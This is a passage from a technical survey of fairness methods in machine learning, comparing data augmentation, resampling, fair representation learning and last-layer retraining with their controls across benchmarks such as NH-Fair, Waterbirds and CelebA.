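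Choosing pairs in this way also balances the classes, a side effect that Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) examined in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*. If 77% of the examples belong to one class, 77% of the pairs' first members and 23% of their second members come from that class. Together, exactly half come from each class, even before any blending. To separate the effect of balancing from that of blending, Teney and colleagues trained on the same pairs without blending them.

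On Waterbirds, the best way of selecting pairs to blend did no better than ordinary resampling, and plain Mixup had lower worst-cell accuracy than ERM. On a set of yearbook portraits, blending pairs from the same class helped. Resampling could not explain that gain, because same-class pairs leave the class balance unchanged. Combining same-class blending with class balancing worked best. Across the five datasets, resampling explained part or all of the improvement from selective blending.

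On Waterbirds, resampling helped and plain Mixup did not, roughly the reverse of the census results. The two sets of results use different measures. Giving every cell equal weight in training directly helps worst-cell accuracy, but balanced batches have no comparable link to calibration. The ranking of Fair Mixup's components therefore depends on the measure and the dataset.

Nobody seems to have directly replicated Halevy and colleagues' experiment. Fair Mixup remains in use, and *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) lists it among the commonly adopted baselines. Method names are not always reliable, though. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* uses "Mixup" for a method that blends examples from different demographic groups. That method needs group labels, so its results don't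 show how plain Mixup performs.

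## Standard image augmentation versus debiasing methods

The usual augmentation methods for photographs alter one image at a time, for example by rotating it, and keep its label, whereas mixup combines two training examples into one. Developers of image classifiers routinely use the single-image methods to raise accuracy, so they are a natural comparison for debiasing methods, which aim to reduce bias. Tan, Hu and Zhang compared debiasing methods with RandAugment, a standard augmentation method, in NH-Fair, the benchmark they introduced in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*.

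### How RandAugment works

RandAugment, which Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues published in 2020, starts from a fixed list of operations. The original list has fourteen. One leaves the image unchanged, five rotate, shear or shift it, and eight change its colours, contrast or sharpness. The developer chooses two numbers: $N$, how many operations to apply, and $M$, how strong they should be. Each time training reaches an image, the program

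1. draws $N$ operations at random, all equally likely;
2. applies them one after another at strength $M$;
3. gives the result to the network with the original label.

With $N = 2$ there are 196 possible sequences, so the network usually sees a different version of the image on each pass. If $t$ stands for a random sequence of operations, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\ell\big(f(t(x_i)),\, y_i\big)\big]$$

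The sensitive attribute does not appear in this formula, and every image keeps the weight $1/n$, so RandAugment cannot help a small group the way balancing does.

Standard image augmentation might help by making memorization harder. The ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on celebrity photographs fitted the training images from its worst group almost perfectly but misclassified most new images from that group. Augmentation keeps changing the pixels in the training images, so a network cannot rely on their exact patterns. The group whose accuracy drops most from training to test could therefore improve the most.

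Random changes could also weaken incidental cues. If photographs of one group tend to show the face in a particular position, shifting the images makes position less useful for predicting the label. This works only for properties that the augmentation alters. Rotating a picture of a bird also rotates the background, so the network can still use the background.

Augmentation may also act like extra data. It turns fifty photographs of a rare cell into thousands of versions with new angles and framings, though these still show the same fifty people.

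Tan and colleagues left out operations that change colour, because skin type is one of their sensitive attributes and altering it could remove information the classifier needs. The remaining operations were probably mostly rotation, shearing and shifting. They also flipped images horizontally at random for every method, including ERM, so their experiment compares a little augmentation with more.

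### The NH-Fair comparison

NH-Fair covers seven image datasets, each with two groups. The benchmark also tests large vision-language models, but without training them on these tasks.

| Dataset | Images | Task | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 200,000 | Wavy hair or not | Men, women |
| UTKFace | 23,000 | Gender | White, other |
| FairFace | 100,000 | Race, in seven classes | Men, women |
| Facet | 30,000 | Face visible or not | Men, women |
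| HAM10000 | 10,000 | Malignant skin lesion or not | Younger, older (divided at 60) |
| Fitz17k | 17,000 | Malignant skin condition or not | Lighter skin, darker skin |
| Waterbirds | 11,000 | Land bird or water bird | Land background, water background |

Tan and colleagues compared ERM with thirteen other methods. RandAugment is the only one of the thirteen without a fairness component. Five of the others have appeared above: resampling by group or cell, Mixup between groups, group DRO, deep feature reweighting, and the ordinary gap penalty, here called GapReg. The remaining seven are:

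- Bias mimicking, which samples the training data so that each class contains the groups in the same proportions.
- Fair influential sampling, which adds the training images that it expects to reduce disparities on validation data.
- Decoupled classifiers, one for each group, which require the sensitive attribute at prediction time.
- LAFTR, an adversarial method that tries to remove the sensitive attribute from the network's internal representation.
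- FSCL, which trains the network to represent images with the same label similarly, whichever group they come from.
- MCDP, which penalizes the largest local difference between the groups' scores.
- OxonFair, which adjusts predictions after training. It handles only two classes, so it has no FairFace result.

Every method started from the same network, a ResNet-18 pretrained on a large set of general photographs. The researchers allowed a search of 100 to 200 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, and they averaged the final results over five runs. The whole benchmark took more than 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. This search was much more thorough than most in the literature, and ERM had the same search budget as the other methods. But the list of settings searched does not include RandAugment's $N$ and $M$, so RandAugment may perform better when tuned than these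 results show.

### Two rules for choosing models

Tan and colleagues did not choose the ERM model and its rivals by the same rule. For ERM, they first recorded the best validation accuracy that any candidate achieved in each group, $u_A$ and $u_B$. They then chose the candidate closest to this ideal pair, the one with the smallest

$$\sqrt{(u_A - \text{acc}_A)^2 + (u_B - \text{acc}_B)^2}$$

Suppose the accuracies in groups A and B are 90% and 80% for the first ERM candidate, 88% and 84% for the second, and 84% and 85% for the third. The highest accuracy in each group gives an ideal pair of 90% and 85%. The candidates' distances from that pair are 5, 2.2 and 6, so the rule selects the second model. Its accuracy gap between groups is 4 points, although the third model's is only 1.

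The rule for the other methods compares each candidate with the chosen ERM model. If any candidates are better for both groups, it picks the one with the smallest gap. Otherwise it looks for candidates that help the worse-served group and harm the other, and again picks the smallest gap. If there are none of these either, it takes the candidate closest to ERM among those that harm both groups. It rejects candidates that help only the better-served group. (On the two medical datasets, both rules use AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one.)

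In the example, if a rival had one candidate at 91% and 85% and another at 88.5% and 86%, the rivals' rule would select the second, whose gap is 2.5 points. That rule therefore favours small gaps and the ERM rule does not, which gives the rivals an advantage when readers compare gaps. Both rules need group labels for the validation data, so even the ERM and RandAugment results depend on those labels.

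With so many candidates, some will beat ERM on the validation data by luck. On each of the seven datasets, deep feature reweighting found a model that beat ERM for both groups on the validation data, but only two of those models also did so on the test data. RandAugment beat ERM for both groups on all seven test sets, by Tan and colleagues' count. The twelve other methods did so in 22 of 83 cases, and the best of them, FSCL, succeeded on four of seven datasets.

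### Both groups gained, but the gap rarely narrowed

According to the paper's abstract, augmentation "consistently" delivers "parity gains". The appendix results below do not support this for the gap in accuracy or AUC. The worse-served group is the one with the lower result in each run, and changes are in percentage points relative to ERM.

| Dataset | Worse-served group under ERM | Change for worse-served group | Change for better-served group | Gap under ERM | Gap under RandAugment |
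|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.76 | +0.13 | +0.17 | 6.76 | 6.80 |
| UTKFace | 91.78 | +0.41 | +0.49 | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| FairFace | 66.34 | +1.35 | +1.92 | 0.87 | 1.44 |
| Facet | 64.25 | +0.69 | +0.16 | 4.31 | 3.78 |
| HAM10000 | 84.68 | −0.01 | +0.87 | 4.11 | 4.99 |
| Fitz17k | 88.39 | +1.76 | +1.35 | 2.92 | 2.51 |
| Waterbirds | 84.20 | +0.32 | +0.59 | 2.87 | 3.14 |

The gap narrowed on Facet and Fitz17k and widened on the other five datasets. None of the seven changes is clearly larger than the variation between runs, so RandAugment appears to have left the gap roughly unchanged. The worse-served group clearly improved on FairFace and Fitz17k, but on HAM10000 it did not improve on average. Tan and colleagues still count HAM10000 among the datasets where both groups did better, which is possible if the worse-served group was not the same in every run.

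(The paper's main results table gives 93.19% as RandAugment's worst-group accuracy on UTKFace. That equals its overall accuracy, which is impossible with a gap of 2.34 points. The appendix has 92.19%.)

Results in the appendix avoid the problem of unequal selection. For ERM, RandAugment and group DRO, Tan and colleagues also chose the models with the highest overall accuracy or AUC, without looking at groups. Under this rule, RandAugment improved both the overall result and the worst-group result on all seven datasets, each by about one point on average. The gap narrowed on four datasets and widened on three, changing by 0.02 points on average. RandAugment also had a better worst-group result on every dataset than group DRO, which is designed to help the worst group, but group DRO had the smaller gap on five.

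RandAugment helps both groups by similar amounts, which is the opposite of levelling down. It therefore improves fairness if fairness is judged by worst-group accuracy, but leaves it roughly unchanged if judged by the gap between groups.

RandAugment also had small effects on the other parity measures. NH-Fair reports demographic parity and equalized odds as scores, 100 minus the gap, and averages the differences over the class labels to get the equalized-odds gap. In the appendix, RandAugment improved demographic parity on five datasets and equalized odds on four, by at most 2.5 points. Some of these changes depend on the table used. On CelebA, RandAugment's demographic parity score is above ERM's 67.20 in one appendix table (67.37) and below it in another (66.99).

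### What the fairness-aware methods did better

Methods that penalize these gaps directly had much larger effects. GapReg reduced the equalized-odds gap on CelebA from 18.1 to 6.1 points, and MCDP reduced the demographic parity gap from 32.8 to 6.9 points. RandAugment changed both gaps by less than half a point, so a developer who has to meet one of these criteria cannot replace a penalty with augmentation.

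However, the penalties reduced accuracy. GapReg also narrowed the accuracy gap on CelebA, from 6.8 to 5.9 points, but it did so by lowering accuracy for both groups, by 1.5 points for the better-served group and 0.6 for the other. MCDP lowered overall accuracy from 86.6% to 80.3%.

Some of the best parity scores may come from classifiers of little use. On HAM10000, where 86% of the lesions are benign, MCDP scored 99.5 for equalized odds and 99.6 for demographic parity. A classifier that called almost every lesion benign would get similar scores. Its AUC could still be respectable, because AUC depends on how the classifier ranks cases, not on its decision threshold. Tan and colleagues do not report true positive rates, which would show whether this happened with MCDP.

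FSCL's results are stronger evidence for a fairness-aware method. On five datasets, FSCL narrowed the gap between groups and raised both worst-group and overall results above ERM's. RandAugment achieved all three improvements on only two datasets. But FSCL reduced worst-group accuracy by 1.2 points on CelebA and 1.7 points on FairFace, while RandAugment raised it on both.

Ranking the methods on each dataset and averaging the ranks gives similar results. Among ERM and the twelve methods with results on all seven datasets, RandAugment ranks first for worst-group performance, with an average rank of 3.3, compared with 6.0 for ERM. For the gap, group DRO ranks first with 4.1, and RandAugment ranks fifth with 6.3, just behind ERM at 5.9. Tan and colleagues used the Nemenyi test to compare such ranks. With thirteen methods and seven datasets, two average ranks must differ by about 6.9 places to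 be significant at the 5% level. The comparison is therefore too small to show whether most of these methods differ or perform the same.

### Evidence for the three explanations

NH-Fair was not designed to explain why augmentation helps. Tan and colleagues suggest that more varied data naturally reduces bias, but they do not report training accuracy by group, which would show whether RandAugment reduced memorization, or any measure of which features the networks used. Tuned weight decay, an $\ell_2$ penalty that should also discourage memorization, changed worst-group results by less than a point on every dataset. Regularization in general is therefore probably not enough to explain the gains on FairFace and Fitz17k, though much stronger penalties might have had more effect.

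The best evidence about incidental cues comes from Waterbirds, where the misleading cue is known to be the background. Tan and colleagues advise caution in using this dataset to assess fairness, but it suits this question. The equalized-odds gap between land and water backgrounds was 33.5 points under ERM and 31.0 under RandAugment, so most of the reliance on background remained. Resampling reduced the gap to 9.1 points and deep feature reweighting to 2.2. Both of these methods use background labels, whereas RandAugment's rotations and shifts leave the bird on the same background.

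This problem is not visible in the accuracy gap on Waterbirds. The gap was only 2.9 points under ERM because each background makes one kind of bird easier to recognize and the other harder, and these effects largely cancel. Both selection rules use accuracy by group, so the problem could not be detected with them either.

If augmentation acts as extra data, it should help most where data are scarce. This fits the result for CelebA, the largest dataset, which had the smallest gain in overall accuracy (0.15 points). But FairFace had the largest gain (1.61 points) despite its 100,000 images, perhaps because distinguishing seven classes is harder.

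Testing whether augmentation favours small groups also requires a dataset whose worse-served group is small. Overall accuracy is the average of the two groups' accuracies, weighted by group size, so the published figures allow a rough estimate of each group's share of the test images. The worse-served group made up about 58% of the images on CelebA, 57% on UTKFace and 23% on Facet. Women are 58% of the people in CelebA and 24% in Facet, so they were probably the worse-served group in both. Facet is the only one of the three datasets with a small worse-served group, and the only one where the gap narrowed. This matches the extra-data explanation, but the change is well within the variation between runs.

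### Unequal augmentation between compared methods

In NH-Fair, the debiasing methods were at a disadvantage because they ran with flipped images only. Their results show how each compares with RandAugment as an alternative, but not what each would add to a system that already uses it. Tan and colleagues tested combinations only in a small supplementary experiment, which added RandAugment to three debiasing methods on two datasets. The gaps for group DRO, together with the earlier results, make up all four conditions of a factorial experiment:

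| Gap in accuracy or AUC | ERM | RandAugment | Group DRO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 2.26 | 2.34 | 2.44 | 1.60 |
| HAM10000 | 4.11 | 4.99 | 4.98 | 3.37 |

On both datasets, each component alone widened the gap slightly and the two together narrowed it. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, especially on HAM10000, so the interaction may be due to chance.

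Tan and colleagues compare the combinations of RandAugment and debiasing methods with ERM, and conclude that on UTKFace adding RandAugment to group DRO or to MCDP improved both fairness and accuracy. Comparing the combinations with RandAugment alone is more informative. On UTKFace, adding group DRO to RandAugment left worst-group accuracy at 92.2% and lowered the better-served group's accuracy by 0.8 points. On HAM10000, it lowered the AUC of both groups. Across the three debiasing methods and two datasets, the best combination beat RandAugment's worst-group result by 0.01 points. In this small experiment, adding a debiasing method to RandAugment did not measurably help the worse-served group.

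More often, a new fairness method is trained with stronger augmentation than its rivals. Rosa, Drummond and Harandi (2022) faced this problem in *A Differentiable Distance Approximation for Fairer Image Classification*, which compared BASE, a penalty on differences in accuracy between groups, with methods including MFD, a fairness-aware method in which one network learns from another. The published MFD results came from training with only simple augmentation, so Rosa and colleagues reran MFD with their own stronger scheme. The task was to predict age group from UTKFace photographs, with race as the sensitive attribute.

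| Method | Accuracy | Average equalized-odds gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, stronger augmentation | 82.5 | 25.8 | 45.3 |
| ERM with cell balancing, stronger augmentation | 83.3 | 21.9 | 43.4 |
| MFD, published result | 74.7 | 17.8 | 28.5 |
| MFD, stronger augmentation | 83.4 | 18.3 | 32.3 |
| BASE, stronger augmentation | 83.8 | 16.0 | 29.0 |

According to the paper's text, stronger augmentation raised the accuracy of the naive classifier (ERM) from 74.7% to 83.1%. The table does not support this, since it lists 74.7% as MFD's published accuracy and 82.5% as ERM's. The table does show how much using the published MFD result distorts the comparison. BASE is 9.1 points more accurate than that result but only 0.4 points more accurate than MFD with the same augmentation, a difference within the uncertainty. As with RandAugment, accuracy rose but the gaps did not shrink. MFD's average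 gap was almost unchanged and its largest gap grew, though the two MFD results may also differ in data splits and tuning.

For CelebA, Rosa and colleagues copied other methods' published results instead of rerunning the experiments. BASE had an average gap of 1.9 points and MFD had 7.4, but some of that difference could come from how each team trained its networks. ERM with cell balancing, which Rosa and colleagues trained themselves, had a gap of 2.1 points. This suggests that the penalty contributed little beyond balancing.

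Uneven augmentation can also be part of the proposed method. In *Data-Driven Analysis of Intersectional Bias in Image Classification*, Yesmin (2025) classified photographs of people, animals and furniture, and defined groups by lighting and background. Her "bias-weighted" augmentation changes images more strongly in classes that have fewer of them. She reports accuracy gains of up to 24 points in rare combinations of class and environment. The baseline rotates images by up to 15 degrees and changes brightness by up to 20%. The new method rotates even the most common class by up to 25 degrees and the rarest by up to 36, changes brightness by up to 50%, and adds noise and blocked-out patches. Comparing the two cannot show whether a gain comes from the weighting or from stronger augmentation in general. A suitable control would apply the new method's changes to every class at the same strength.

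The weights also depend only on the class, not on lighting or background, so the method is closer to class balancing than to a fairness-aware method. The experiment is weak evidence anyway, because it has only two runs per method.

### When augmentation does harm

Augmentation depends on an altered image still fitting its label, which may be true for some classes and not others. The colour of a skin lesion can be evidence of malignancy, so a colour change that is harmless in photographs of birds could mislead a network that diagnoses skin cancer. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported in 2022 that random cropping, one of the most common forms of augmentation, reduced a standard network's accuracy on one class, barn spiders, from 68% to 46%. If such a class is more common in one group, accuracy for that group may fall even though average accuracy rises. The group averages in NH-Fair could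 hide such a loss. On FairFace, they compare men with women, so they would not show whether RandAugment had made one of the seven racial categories harder to recognize.

Another risk of synthetic images is that the generator may change characteristics the developer did not intend to change. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, studied this in the detection of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays. They selected training data in which sex and disease were strongly related. At a bias level of 0.9, for example, 90% of the men were healthy and 90% of the women had the disease. They then generated one synthetic image for each real one, with the proportions reversed, so that sex and disease were unrelated in the combined data.

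They compared three ways to generate an image with a different disease status:

- The deterministic method changes the disease and keeps age, sex and lung volume as they were.
- The undirected method also updates age and lung volume to match their statistical association with the disease.
- The causal method changes only what the disease is assumed to affect. In their model, age influences pleural effusion and both influence lung volume, so adding the disease changes lung volume but not age.

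In the original data, patients with pleural effusion were older on average (63.1 years, compared with 58.7), so the healthy patients that the undirected method generates tend to be younger. The new images weaken the link between sex and disease but strengthen the one between age and disease, and a classifier trained on them may rely on signs of age instead.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether this mattered by training classifiers on the augmented data and evaluating them on X-rays from a different collection. The table shows the difference, in AUC points, between the best-served and worst-served of five age groups, which was 8.7 without augmentation.

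| Method | New images | Edited real images |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Undirected | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Causal | 5.2 | 6.7 |

All three methods narrowed the age gap, and the undirected method narrowed it least. The differences between the methods were statistically significant. Reliance on age is a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not measure it directly. The gap by sex, which the augmentation was meant to reduce, fell only slightly, from 2.1 points to between 1.9 and 2.0.

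The causal method was not clearly fairer than the deterministic one, which needs no assumptions about causes, but it was more accurate when labels were scarce. Averaged over all bias levels and amounts of labelling, the classifier's AUC was 78.9 without augmentation, 80.7 with newly generated images from the deterministic method, 82.2 with those from the undirected method and 82.3 with those from the causal method. The causal method also depends on having the right causal model. In a separate experiment with images of coloured digits, reversing the assumed causal direction made it as inaccurate as the worse of the other two methods.

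None of the generators could make up for the missing examples when every man in the training data was healthy and every woman had the disease. AUC was 50.3 without augmentation, about the level of guessing, and at most 51.8 with synthetic images.

All three methods use each patient's sex to decide which images to generate, so the experiment compares fairness-aware methods only with one another and with training on the biased data alone. A generic control would add the same number of synthetic images in the original proportions and show how much of the narrower age gap came from having more images.

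## Pretraining and representation learning without a fairness objective

Fair representation learning changes what a network extracts from its training examples, whereas augmentation and reweighting change the examples themselves or how much each one counts. In most deep classifiers, an encoder $E$ turns an input $x$ into a shorter list of numbers, $z = E(x)$, called the representation, and a classifier $C$ predicts the label from $z$. The ResNet-18 networks in NH-Fair reduce the roughly 150,000 colour values of a photograph to 512 numbers.

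A fair representation $z$ contains no information about the sensitive attribute $a$ but keeps as much other information as possible. If $z$ is statistically independent of $a$, then so is every prediction that depends only on $z$, and demographic parity holds. The same would be true of classifiers that other developers later train on $z$ alone.

LAFTR, the adversarial method in NH-Fair, adds a discriminator $D$ that learns to predict $a$ from $z$. The encoder and classifier train to minimize

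$$\ell_y\big(C(z), y\big) - \gamma\, \ell_a\big(D(z), a\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards the encoder when the discriminator fails. In the version for equalized odds, the discriminator also receives the true label, so the encoder has to remove only the information about $a$ that the label does not already provide. A related method, CFair, trains a separate discriminator for each label.

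FFVAE starts from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and learns to reconstruct it. FFVAE splits the compressed representation $z$ into a sensitive part, which the developer can discard, and a remainder. FSCL uses contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of some pairs of images together and pushes others apart. FSCL pulls together images that have the same label but come from different groups.

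### Controls and two separate claims

The control for LAFTR is the same encoder and classifier with $\gamma = 0$, which is ERM. The control for FFVAE is an ordinary autoencoder, since compression alone might discard incidental detail. The control for FSCL is contrastive learning that ignores groups. NH-Fair does not include this last control, so FSCL's good results there could come from contrastive learning in general rather than from its fairness objective.

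Two broader alternatives are self-supervised pretraining, in which the encoder learns from unlabelled data, and retraining only the last layer of a pretrained network.

People who recommend better representations for fairness may mean that these raise accuracy for every group, which researchers can test by measuring accuracy by group. They may instead mean that better representations reduce dependence on the sensitive attribute. To test this for the predictions, researchers measure gaps in demographic parity or equalized odds. To test it for the representation, they freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict $a$ from $z$. With two groups of equal size, 50% accuracy is no better than chance, while 100% shows that the attribute is available in $z$, though $C$ may not use it.

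### Sensitive information after mitigation

In 2021, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, trained about 3,000 models and probed their representations. One of their two datasets consists of handwritten digits on red or blue backgrounds. The task is to tell even digits from odd ones, and the background colour plays the role of the sensitive attribute. The test set always has four equal cells, while the training data vary:

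- Balanced: half of the digits in each class are blue.
- Rare: only 0.1% are blue, or 25 images per class.
- Correlated: 10% of the even digits and 90% of the odd ones are blue.

The table compares two adversarial methods, LAFTR and CFair, with two networks that have no fairness term. The fully connected network (MLP) is the matched control because LAFTR and CFair use the same kind of encoder. The convolutional network (CNN) has an architecture designed for images. Each entry gives accuracy, the average equalized-odds gap in points, and the probe's accuracy.

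| Training data | MLP | CNN | LAFTR | CFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 95 / 3 / 91 | 96 / 2 / 56 | 96 / 2 / 100 | 94 / 2 / 100 |
| Rare | 77 / 41 / 67 | 93 / 8 / 50 | 91 / 9 / 80 | 78 / 6 / 100 |
| Correlated | 81 / 35 / 96 | 88 / 22 / 85 | 92 / 15 / 98 | 82 / 33 / 100 |

When blue digits were rare, LAFTR cut the MLP's gap from 41 to 9 points. The CNN did almost as well without a fairness objective, and a probe of it detected no trace of the background colour. Comparing LAFTR only with its matched control would have missed that a more suitable architecture solves this problem about equally well. With correlated data, LAFTR's gap was 7 points smaller than the CNN's and its accuracy was 4 points higher. When the correlation rose to 99%, every method failed, with gaps of at least 66 points.

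In all three conditions, the probe recovered the background colour more often from LAFTR's representation than from the MLP's. Reddy and colleagues suspect that the adversarial methods narrow gaps mainly because their loss functions give the groups equal weight. If so, these methods need to be compared with group balancing alone, but the benchmark has no such condition. It also has no plain autoencoder to compare with FFVAE.

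The benchmark's reporting also favours the mitigation methods. For each measure, the tables give the best test result over all settings, which for LAFTR and CFair included five values of $\gamma$. The smallest gap and the probe result may therefore come from different models. CFair's average equalized-odds gap of 6 points in the rare condition cannot come from a single model, because on a test set with equal cells the demographic parity gap is never larger than the average equalized-odds gap, and CFair's lowest demographic parity gap was 34 points. The 6 points probably combine the best true positive result from one setting with the best false positive result from another.

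On the other dataset, Adult, with age as the sensitive attribute, adversarial removal worked better. When age and income were correlated, the probe scored 65% for the MLP, 54% for CFair and 47% for LAFTR. CFair also raised accuracy from 71% to 80% and reduced the gap from 23 to 4 points. FFVAE did not hide age at all, and its probe scored 98%. But LAFTR's representation has only 8 numbers, compared with 16 for the MLP's and 60 for CFair's, and this may explain some of LAFTR's success at hiding age. The test set for this condition also has only 908 people.

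### Why removal rarely raises accuracy

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved that removing the sensitive attribute $a$ from a representation cannot be useful without reducing performance when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. They divide the input into features $x_Z$, which the condition itself causes, and features $x_A$, which the sensitive attribute causes. In photographs of skin lesions, these might be the lesion and the surrounding skin tone. A representation that is independent of $a$ can use only $x_Z$.

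They call removal *effective* if ERM would have encoded the attribute and the fair representation does not. It is *harmless* if the fair representation is as informative about the label as the whole input. In terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, the two conditions are

$$I(a;\, z_{\text{ERM}}) > I(a;\, z_{\text{fair}}) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(y;\, z_{\text{fair}}) = I(y;\, x_Z, x_A)$$

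Suppose that $x_A$ helps to predict the label in the training data even when $x_Z$ is known. ERM will use it, so removal is effective. But $x_A$ is just as informative in test data from the same distribution, so removing it loses information about the label. Now suppose that $x_A$ adds nothing once $x_Z$ is known. Removing it is harmless, but an ideal ERM model would not have used it. Removal can be both effective and harmless only if the training and test data differ.

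The proof assumes that ERM learns exactly the relevant features, which in principle takes unlimited data. A real network trained on a small sample may pick up irrelevant traces of the attribute, and removing them could improve accuracy. Jones and colleagues looked for such gains in 660 training runs covering eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, drawn from five medical image collections. When training and test data came from the same distribution, adversarial training lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in every combination. The losses were largest where the attribute was hardest to read from the image, perhaps because features of the group and of the disease are more entangled there.

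They also trained models on deliberately biased data and tested them on unbiased data. In this setup, adversarial training helped the disadvantaged group only when that group's training images had been corrupted and the attribute was easy to read from them.

The theorem concerns accuracy, so it doesn't count against removing an attribute to achieve demographic parity. But *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* reports that LAFTR improved demographic parity over ERM on only two of seven datasets in NH-Fair, and equalized odds on two. It lowered worst-group performance on four datasets, by up to 3 points, but raised it by 4.4 points on Facet, more than any other method. Each round of training and testing also took about 46% longer than with ERM. The benchmark tried only fairness coefficients between 0.1 and 1 for LAFTR and chose models based on accuracy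 by group, so stronger settings might have improved parity more.

### Self-supervised and pretrained encoders

Labels may reflect human prejudice, so self-supervised learning, which trains an encoder without them, could make models fairer. Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024) tested this on medical and behavioural data in *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*. They trained an encoder to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same recording, then fine-tuned it on labelled data. They compared it with a network of the same design that used labels from the start.

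They measured fairness by parity deviation. For two groups with false positive rates of 12% and 10%, the ratio is 1.2 and the deviation from equality is 0.2. The table gives averages over several such ratios. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Dataset and task | AUC, supervised | AUC, self-supervised | Deviation, supervised | Deviation, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, death in hospital | 0.839 | 0.829 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
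| MESA, asleep or awake | 0.830 | 0.811 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| GLOBEM, depression | 0.534 | 0.524 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The abstract's "up to a 30% increase in fairness" comes from GLOBEM, where the confidence intervals for both models' AUCs include 0.5, so neither model clearly beats guessing. For GLOBEM participants with disabilities, AUC fell from 0.613 to 0.323 under self-supervision, although both figures are very uncertain.

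MIMIC is a better test because the models work there. Self-supervision lowered AUC in 13 of the 15 reported groups, which are defined by age, ethnicity, sex, insurance and language. The AUC for Black patients was 7.7 points below the overall AUC with the supervised model and 7.0 points below with the self-supervised one. Their AUC fell slightly, from 0.762 to 0.759, but the gap narrowed because the overall AUC fell further, which is a mild form of levelling down. Yfantidou and colleagues did not test any fairness-aware methods, but they recommend doing so.

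Results on faces are more favourable. *A Self-Supervised Learning Pipeline for Demographically Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) reports that its pipeline achieved better accuracy and demographic parity than the same model trained from scratch with labels. Weighting the training examples as an additional step raised accuracy by 0.32% but did not necessarily improve fairness. However, the pipeline was built for demographic fairness, so its success is weaker evidence for self-supervision in general.

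Ordinary pretraining with labels has a clearer effect on accuracy. Tan and colleagues found that networks initialized with weights from ImageNet, a large set of general photographs, usually performed better than networks trained from scratch, both overall and on the worst-performing group, but the gaps between groups did not consistently shrink.

NH-Fair also compares pretrained features with debiased versions of them. CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, classifies a photograph by finding the description that best matches it, without training on the task. FairerCLIP transforms CLIP's representations to make them statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. SFID identifies the features that carry information about the attribute and replaces their values. The table shows worst-group accuracy, followed by the equalized-odds gap.

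| Dataset | CLIP | FairerCLIP | SFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 67.4 / 16.3 | 67.3 / 16.2 | 66.4 / 4.3 |
| UTKFace | 95.9 / 2.0 | 96.1 / 1.8 | 96.0 / 1.6 |
| FairFace | 57.2 / 2.8 | 56.4 / 3.2 | 51.6 / 2.9 |
| Waterbirds | 74.5 / 26.0 | 73.5 / 26.8 | 72.8 / 4.4 |

FairerCLIP had little effect. SFID greatly reduced the equalized-odds gap on CelebA and Waterbirds, where the gap had been large, but it did not raise worst-group accuracy on either. Some of the reduction may come from predicting the more common label too often. SFID's overall accuracy was 72.1% on CelebA and 75.7% on Waterbirds, while always predicting that label would score about 68% and 78%.

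### Retraining only the last layer

If an encoder already contains the right features but the last layer weights them badly, a developer can keep the encoder and refit that layer on held-out data. Deep feature reweighting does this with data balanced across groups or cells. Hill and colleagues also describe three versions that need no group labels. The plain version uses held-out data of any composition, the second balances the classes, and the third, automatic feature reweighting, weights the examples with the intention of balancing groups implicitly. Only the plain and class-balanced versions can serve as fairness-unaware controls. If deep feature reweighting were compared only with ERM, the effect of group balance could not be separated from the effect of refitting on new data.

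NH-Fair includes only the version with balanced groups. That version raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.2% to 89.1%, so the original encoder must have learned to recognize the birds even though it relied on the background. On the six datasets about people, worst-group performance rose by at most 0.2 points and fell by up to 3.9, so the remaining errors there probably have less to do with how the last layer weights the features than on Waterbirds.

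Retraining one layer can also make a fairness penalty work better. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) compared penalized training of a whole network on CelebA with fairness-aware training of its last layer alone. The whole network fitted the training data perfectly, with no gap in error rates between groups, but had a gap of 0.499 on the test data. The same problem made MinDiff ineffective in wide networks. The last layer alone could not fit all the training data, and its gap was 0.308 in training and 0.327 on the test data, with practically the same test accuracy as the whole network. Because both conditions have a fairness component, the comparison shows where to apply one but does not test whether last-layer retraining needs it.

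### Swapping gendered words

For text, the usual fairness-aware augmentation is counterfactual data augmentation. It adds a copy of each training sentence with the gendered words swapped, so "he explained the situation to her" becomes "she explained the situation to him", and keeps the label the same. A variant called counterfactual data substitution instead replaces each sentence with its swapped copy half the time, at random, so the dataset stays the same size.

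Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, is a natural control because it uses no information about which words are gendered. In 2020, Webster and colleagues found that stronger dropout and counterfactual augmentation could each reduce how strongly the language models BERT and ALBERT associated professions with one gender. Based on such results, they recommended general-purpose mitigation.

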